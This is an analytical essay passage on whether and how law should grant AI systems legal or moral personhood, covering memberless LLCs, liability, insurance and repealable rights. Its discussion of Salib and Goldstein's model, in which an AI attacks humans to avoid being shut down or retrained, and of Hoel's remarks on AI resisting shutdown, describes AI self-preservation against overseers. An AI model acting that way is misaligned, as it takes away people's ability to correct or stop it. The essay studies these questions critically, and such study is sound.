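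The main objection concerns the fourth step. LLC statutes commonly dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period, often 90 or 180 days. Bayern argued that some statutes let the operating agreement lengthen or remove this period. Matthew Scherer disputed this in 2017, starting with New York law. The period gives a dead owner's estate time to bring in a new member, and a judge may well refuse to let a founder use it to keep a company permanently without members. A variation avoids the problem by having two companies own each other, so each has a member but no human members. A judge who disliked the first arrangement would probably dislike this one too.

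It is also unclear what an operating agreement means once nobody is left to enforce it. If the program loses money or breaks down, no member can replace it. A creditor could sue the company, but somebody would have to accept the papers and instruct a lawyer, and the program might not be able to arrange that.

The worry that personhood would shield people from liability applies here too. Courts can sometimes disregard an ordinary company and make its owners pay, but a company without members has no owners to pursue. The founder would be the obvious target, particularly if she left too little money in the company to cover foreseeable harm, but she may be dead or hard to find.

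The exclusion statutes do not clearly prevent any of this, though Ohio's bill would. A state could also require every LLC to have a human member. Other states might then compete for the business, as American states have long done for incorporations.

Even if Bayern's method works, it does nothing for a system with a moral claim. The legal person is the company, and the company owns the software. A program that could suffer would still be property, and whoever wrote the operating agreement would have decided what the company may do with it.

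### Why the past may mislead

AI can already draft statutes and briefs, so a committee that needed two years to write a model act might now need much less. But drafting seldom held up the earlier cases. Tennessee's bill on AI personhood spent most of its time waiting in a subcommittee, and Thaler's cases spent most of theirs on appeal. Faster drafting also helps opponents. About 60 objections were enough to stop the tax authority's plan for LLCs in the early 1980s, and opponents could now use software to produce tens of thousands.

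Public attention is high, as the bills on AI personhood in a dozen American states suggest. Attention seems to produce first rulings, but it does less to settle an entity's status, as the case of frozen embryos shows. It also lets people know early that they may lose something, so they have time to organise.

Many AI systems can appear at once, whereas New York's early legislators could see how one manufacturing corporation behaved before deciding about the next. A company can run as many copies of an AI model as it has computers for, and a ruling about one copy would presumably apply to the rest. Some disputes would reach court sooner, because a fault in one copy would harm many customers in the same week. A court would also need to know whether the model, each copy or each conversation counts as one entity. Turner lists a way to identify or register AI systems as a useful feature of any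 law giving them legal personality.

The consequences of a delay also depend on how many entities it affects. Many of the specialists Caviola and Saad surveyed expected that, within ten years of the first digital mind, such minds might together have as much capacity for welfare as billions of humans. The nine-year wait for a general rule in the American animal cases directly affected a handful of chimpanzees and elephants. A wait of the same length, starting with the first digital mind, could last through nearly all of the growth those specialists expected.

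Finally, AI systems keep changing while lawmakers deliberate. At the latest rate, the length of task that AI models can finish would double four times in the 15 months Tennessee spent on its bill, and 20 times in the six years the UN spent on its model law. A rule about what a machine can do may be out of date before it takes effect. For example, Singapore's test for mistakes in automated trades already works poorly for programs that learn from data.

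Rules about people's conduct last longer. Germany's 1909 rule on car keepers, for example, hardly had to change for driverless cars. Lawmakers could attribute an AI agent's contracts or accidents to its user or operator in much the same way, however capable the agent becomes. They can't settle a claim to moral status this way, because it depends on what the system itself is like. Evidence about one model may not apply to its replacement a few months later, whereas Happy was the same elephant throughout her case.

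## Is it better to settle the question early or to leave it open?

If lawmakers decide the status of advanced AI now, they have to guess what it will be like. If they wait until they know, companies and their customers may already depend on whatever arrangement has grown up in the meantime. The British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can easily change its course but don't know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, change has become slow and expensive.

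Collingridge advised choosing options that would be easy to correct if they turned out to be wrong. This advice does not by itself favour acting early or late, because refusing status can be as hard to correct as granting it. Writers on AI personhood disagree about which mistake would be worse and which could be undone.

### Refuse for now

Chesterman thinks any state could make an AI system a legal person, but none has to, and at present none should. He would fill gaps in liability by making code traceable, imposing strict duties of oversight and requiring financial security against possible harm. He would reconsider if a system ever showed sustained consciousness, empathy and accountability.

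He draws on Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, who warned in 2017 that people could use AI entities as shields against liability. The International Tin Council, which governments set up to prop up the price of tin, protected its members from liability in this way. It ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds. The House of Lords held in 1989 that its creditors could not make the member governments pay, because the Council was a separate legal person.

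AI companies already use rights as a defence. In *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) points out that Character.AI and OpenAI have each invoked the First Amendment right to free speech over a teenager's suicide. When the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI, it also argued that it offered ChatGPT "as is" and that the boy had got round its safeguards. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, call robot rights a smoke screen. They think robot rights should be compared to corporate rights, which in their view have mostly helped business at the expense of workers, consumers and voters.

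Refusing legal status to software works as long as somebody can be held responsible for what it does, but it works less well when the software's makers are anonymous or dead. Chesterman answers that a legislature could create a new juridical person if that problem became serious, which is reasonable if the software spreads slowly. His position is weaker on moral status. He would wait for a machine to demonstrate that it experiences the world, but there is no agreed test for that, so the wait could last indefinitely.

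### Rule it out

In *The Rights Monster* (2026), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and the physicist Anthony Aguirre argue for a firmer refusal. They hold that natural personhood belongs to a subject with a single stream of experience that lasts over time and includes pleasure and pain. They think current AI systems are probably not conscious. They also argue that even if the systems are conscious, it is the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, partly because the systems run as many copies at once.

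They also oppose treating AI systems like companies, because they expect almost any right to lead to more. Hoel's summary, *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (2026), uses elections as an example. American companies can spend money to influence elections, so an AI system in charge of a company could too. If AI systems got the vote, they could copy themselves until they outnumbered human voters.

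According to Hoel and Aguirre, Delaware is exploring a company run entirely by an AI agent. Brakel (2026) notes in *Should AIs be people too?* that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed "non-human corporations" in the Financial Times in June 2026.

The history of the corporation supports the worry about a slippery slope, since American companies gained constitutional rights one at a time and were still gaining them in 2010. The history of ships does not support it, since claimants have sued ships for at least four centuries and ships still have no claims of their own. Hoel would reply that an AI system, unlike a ship, can argue for its own rights and is easy to mistake for a human being. An AI entity that owns property and can hire lawyers may therefore gain further rights quickly, while one that can only be sued may gain few or none.

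Hoel and Aguirre recommend keeping a natural person in control of every AI system, registering the systems, and making their decisions readable in court. They also want developers to build AI that is unlikely to be conscious. Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, starts from a lookup table, which matches each input to a stored answer in one step. It does so little internal processing that it could count as conscious only under a theory that judges consciousness purely by behaviour. He proposes making AI designs more like lookup tables, breaking up anything that might unify experience, and deliberately failing the conditions for consciousness that popular theories set.

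If this worked, there would be no moral claim to rule on. But a lookup table that behaved intelligently would have to be astronomically large, and nobody has shown how close a useful system could get to one. Hoel also expects a system that knows it isn't conscious to accept being shut down more readily. He concedes that it might still resist for unselfish reasons. It might also resist because it couldn't finish its task once switched off, a reason that doesn't depend on consciousness.

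### Rights for human safety

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that some rights for AI would protect people. They have in mind systems about as capable as humans, whose goals differ from their owners'. The owner of such a system has good reason to shut it down or retrain it. Knowing this, the system has good reason to disable the people who might do so. They call either move an attack and give the outcomes these illustrative values:

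| | AI attacks | AI does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | Humans 1,000, AI 1,000 | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans do not attack** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | Humans 3,000, AI 3,000 |

If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If it doesn't, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Whatever the AI does, humans do better by attacking, and the same is true for the AI. So both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

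Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, because it already expects to be shut down. Humans would lose about as much from a right not to be shut down as the AI would gain, so the AI would have little reason to believe humans would respect it. If the two sides signed a peace treaty, no court would be left to enforce it after a breach.

Salib and Goldstein propose smaller bargains instead. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. It would need the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harmed it. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking. Attacking is still the best response to an opponent who is about to attack, so each side also needs some assurance that the other won't. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help signal that humans intend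 to trade.

The result depends on the trading lasting. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less, because they say it would generally just increase the number of trades needed. With their own figures, however, discounting could mean that no number of trades is enough. If each trade has more than a 0.06 per cent chance of being the last, the expected value of all future trades is below 5,000, however long they might continue. At one trade a day, that is about a 20 per cent chance each year that trading ends. Companies retire AI models often enough for this to matter. More frequent or more valuable trades would ease the problem.

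People also need something to sell. Even an AI that was better than humans at everything might hire them to look after its servers, if it was short of computer chips and had more valuable uses for them. But people need energy to live, unlike chips, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy might prefer to seize the supply.

Property would make a hostile AI more powerful, but they argue that it would also give the AI something to lose, so fines and other penalties could deter it. They would refuse AI systems any right to copy themselves, to improve themselves or to keep their workings private. Because changing the law is slow, they want lawmakers to start now. But they are asking people to give valuable powers to systems whose goals they distrust, based on a model that treats "humans" as a single player.

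### A status like a human being's

Alexander, Simon and Pinard asked in 2025 which legal status for AI systems would keep the law most coherent in the long run. They thought that treating the systems of that year as objects was adequate. For some advanced future systems, they tentatively preferred a status modelled on natural persons, with rights that the state could not simply take away. They thought that making such a system a juridical person, like a company, would solve some problems and create others.

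Several prominent people in AI, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, worry that giving AI systems rights would prevent anyone from switching off a dangerous one. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) answers that American law balances one party's rights against other people's safety. Under this approach, permanently deleting an AI person might be unlawful, but suspending it and storing its data for a possible restart would be lawful in almost every case that matters for safety.

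An off-switch for AI systems resembles a government's power to quarantine an infected person or detain a dangerous patient, subject to some form of review. But unlike a detained patient, who can complain, a suspended AI system can do nothing until somebody restarts it. Its right to exist would therefore depend on a reviewer who had little to gain from turning it back on. Alexander and Simon do not recommend building systems that would qualify for personhood, and they offer the off-switch as a fallback in case a ban on building them fails.

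### One power at a time

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) would avoid choosing a single status. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* treats personhood as a bundle, as Kurki does, so lawmakers could give an AI system only the parts needed to solve a particular problem, without deciding whether it was conscious. According to *Examining Batenka’s Legal Personhood Framework for Models*, Nadia Banteka, who counted the grounds that American judges rely on, has also proposed a sliding scale instead of all-or-nothing personhood.

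Alexander, Simon and Pinard thought that hybrids, which give an entity only some parts of a legal status, would probably fail and make the law less coherent. The historical evidence is mixed. Hybrids can last, since Louisiana has treated embryos as persons for some purposes for 40 years, and a ship can owe debts without owning anything. But English wives waited decades for the missing parts of their legal status. A piecemeal approach therefore suits a practical problem better than a moral claim, because an entity that gets only the parts other people find useful may never get the ones it needs.

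### Entities that cost nothing to create

Before giving AI entities limited liability, lawmakers would have to decide who pays when an entity cannot. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) sets out an argument on this question by Claudio Zucca, an economist at the European Investment Bank. His argument rests on three differences between AI entities and ordinary companies.

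The first is that AI entities cost almost nothing to create. Suppose a delivery firm has £5 million and runs 1,000 AI agents. If an agent causes £1 million of damage, the victim can recover all of it. If the firm makes each agent a separate legal person with £5,000, the victim can recover only £5,000, although the total capital is the same. Putting ten agents in each entity raises that only to £50,000. A minimum capital requirement for each entity therefore achieves little, because the owner decides how many entities to split the business into.

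The second is that many entities run on the same model, so they can all fail together. Suppose an insurer covers the 1,000 agents, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of causing £100,000 of harm. If the accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten a year and a bill of about £1 million. If one shared defect causes them all, pooling the agents does not spread the risk. The average bill is the same, but the insurer may pay nothing for decades and then owe £100 million at once.

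The third is that the usual capital rules may give insurers almost no reward for preventing a rare failure that many entities share. Insurance regulators commonly require enough capital to survive 99.5 per cent of years, or 199 in 200. A shared failure with a one in 250 chance each year could fall outside that requirement. The insurer would then not have to hold capital against it, so insisting on a safer model would not reduce the capital it needs.

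Zucca concludes that the developer's incentives matter most, since only the developer can fix the model. The developer would take enough care only if it had to bear nearly all of the losses that the businesses using its model could not pay. He compares this with the 5 per cent of the risk that banks must keep when they bundle loans and sell them to investors. According to Legal Theory Blog, he proposes adding together the liabilities of entities under common control, making developers liable for defects and requiring them to hold capital against that liability, and judging capital rules partly by the incentives they create.

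His argument is theoretical, because there are no AI entities with limited liability to study. It is still a serious difficulty for Salib and Goldstein, because a fine that would deter an AI with something to lose won't deter one that can move its money into a new entity overnight.

### What legislators could undo

Courts and legislatures have taken back quite a few rights and statuses, although Chesterman writes that the circle of legal persons widens slowly but "rarely shrinks". *Tool or Colleague?* criticises the related habit of presenting AI rights as the next step in a long progressive expansion.

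| Right or status | Granted | Withdrawn | Lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganges and Yamuna as legal persons | 2017 | 2017 (suspended) | 109 days |
| AI as inventor, Australia | 2021 | 2022 | Under 9 months |
| Lake Erie's legal rights, Toledo, Ohio | 2019 | 2020 | 1 year |
| General incorporation of manufacturers, New Jersey | 1816 | 1819 | 3 years |
| General incorporation of manufacturers, Ohio | 1812 | 1824 | 12 years |
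| Women's right to vote, New Jersey | 1776 | 1807 | 31 years |

These examples are not a complete count. In the first three cases, a court removed the new status when hardly anyone depended on it yet. A status that investors rely on is much harder to remove. In 1816 New Hampshire tried to take control of Dartmouth College by rewriting its charter, but the US Supreme Court held in 1819 that the charter was a contract, which the state could not impair.

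But reliance protects a status mainly when the people who rely on it have influence. Women in New Jersey had voted for decades when an all-male legislature took the vote from them in 1807, and women in the state did not regain it until 1920. If this pattern holds for AI, a company run by software would be hard to abolish once it had lenders and shareholders, but a rule protecting AI systems for their own sake would be easy to repeal because no voter would lose money.

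People also come to rely on decisions to refuse status. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, it paid slaveholders £20 million in compensation, about 40 per cent of the government's annual spending. Whatever AI systems turn out to be, companies that have invested hundreds of billions of pounds in owning them would have a strong interest in keeping them as property. Leaving the question open therefore makes it harder to grant them status later.

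### Rules that can be changed

In the Dartmouth case, Justice Joseph Story suggested that legislatures could avoid the same problem in future by reserving, when they granted a charter, the power to change it. States began writing this power into new charters, and later into their general incorporation laws. A legislature that gave AI entities any status could do the same, so that lenders would know from the start that the rules might change.

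Critics of the exclusion statutes want refusals to be provisional too. The Regulatory Review found no expiry date or scientific review in any of the laws and bills it examined. It suggests that a refusal should lapse after ten years unless legislators renew it, or that legislators should have to reconsider it if a body such as the US National Academies found that the science had changed. Supporters of the bills mostly want to stop companies from blaming their software, and a refusal with an expiry date would do that equally well until it expired.

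A later legislature can repeal any of these statutes, but somebody would have to take up an unpopular cause, whereas an expiry date forces a vote. The Regulatory Review also warns that a permanent refusal would discourage research. In 1996 Congress barred a federal health agency from using its money to promote gun control. The law did not prohibit research on gun violence, but funding for that research fell by 96 per cent and stayed low for 24 years.

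Ten years may be too long, given how fast AI models are improving. Expiry dates work better for refusals than for grants, because nothing happens after a refusal lapses until somebody asks for a status, whereas a company's creditors, staff and landlord immediately need to know what happens to their claims when its legal existence lapses. Legislators may also ignore the date, as the Dutch government did in 1612 when the East India Company needed to keep its investors' money. A temporary grant would need rules for winding the entity up and a legislature willing to apply them.

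A 2022 British act offers an example of expert review. Under the act, a committee reports on whether the government has properly considered animals' welfare in making policy, and ministers must respond to Parliament. The Regulatory Review describes this as an alternative to deciding by statute which species qualify, although the act does list the animals it covers and lets ministers add other invertebrates without a new act. A similar committee on AI could report on each generation of models without giving any of them rights.

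Registration is useful whichever position is right. Zucca's plan to combine the liabilities of related entities requires a record of who controls them, and Hoel and Aguirre want such a record so that humans remain responsible. However, registers tend to miss the hardest cases. People who release software anonymously are unlikely to register it. A bank or hosting company could still refuse to serve an unregistered agent.

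Compulsory insurance has worked for cars because most crashes are unrelated. It would also suit AI agents that ran on different models. If thousands of agents shared a model, they could all fail at once, so the insurer would need a claim against the developer. Otherwise it would be promising to pay for a disaster it could not afford.

The narrowest tool is a status limited to one purpose. Chesterman's options include letting AI systems act for people in fields such as trading or logistics, but never in their own name. The widower's mail-order agent needs little more than this. A statute could let the agent keep paying the drivers and the rent for 90 days after his death, from his money and under his executors' supervision. The agent could not sign a new lease or start another company. If the rule worked badly, a legislature could repeal it, and no one's business would depend on it for more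 than 90 days.
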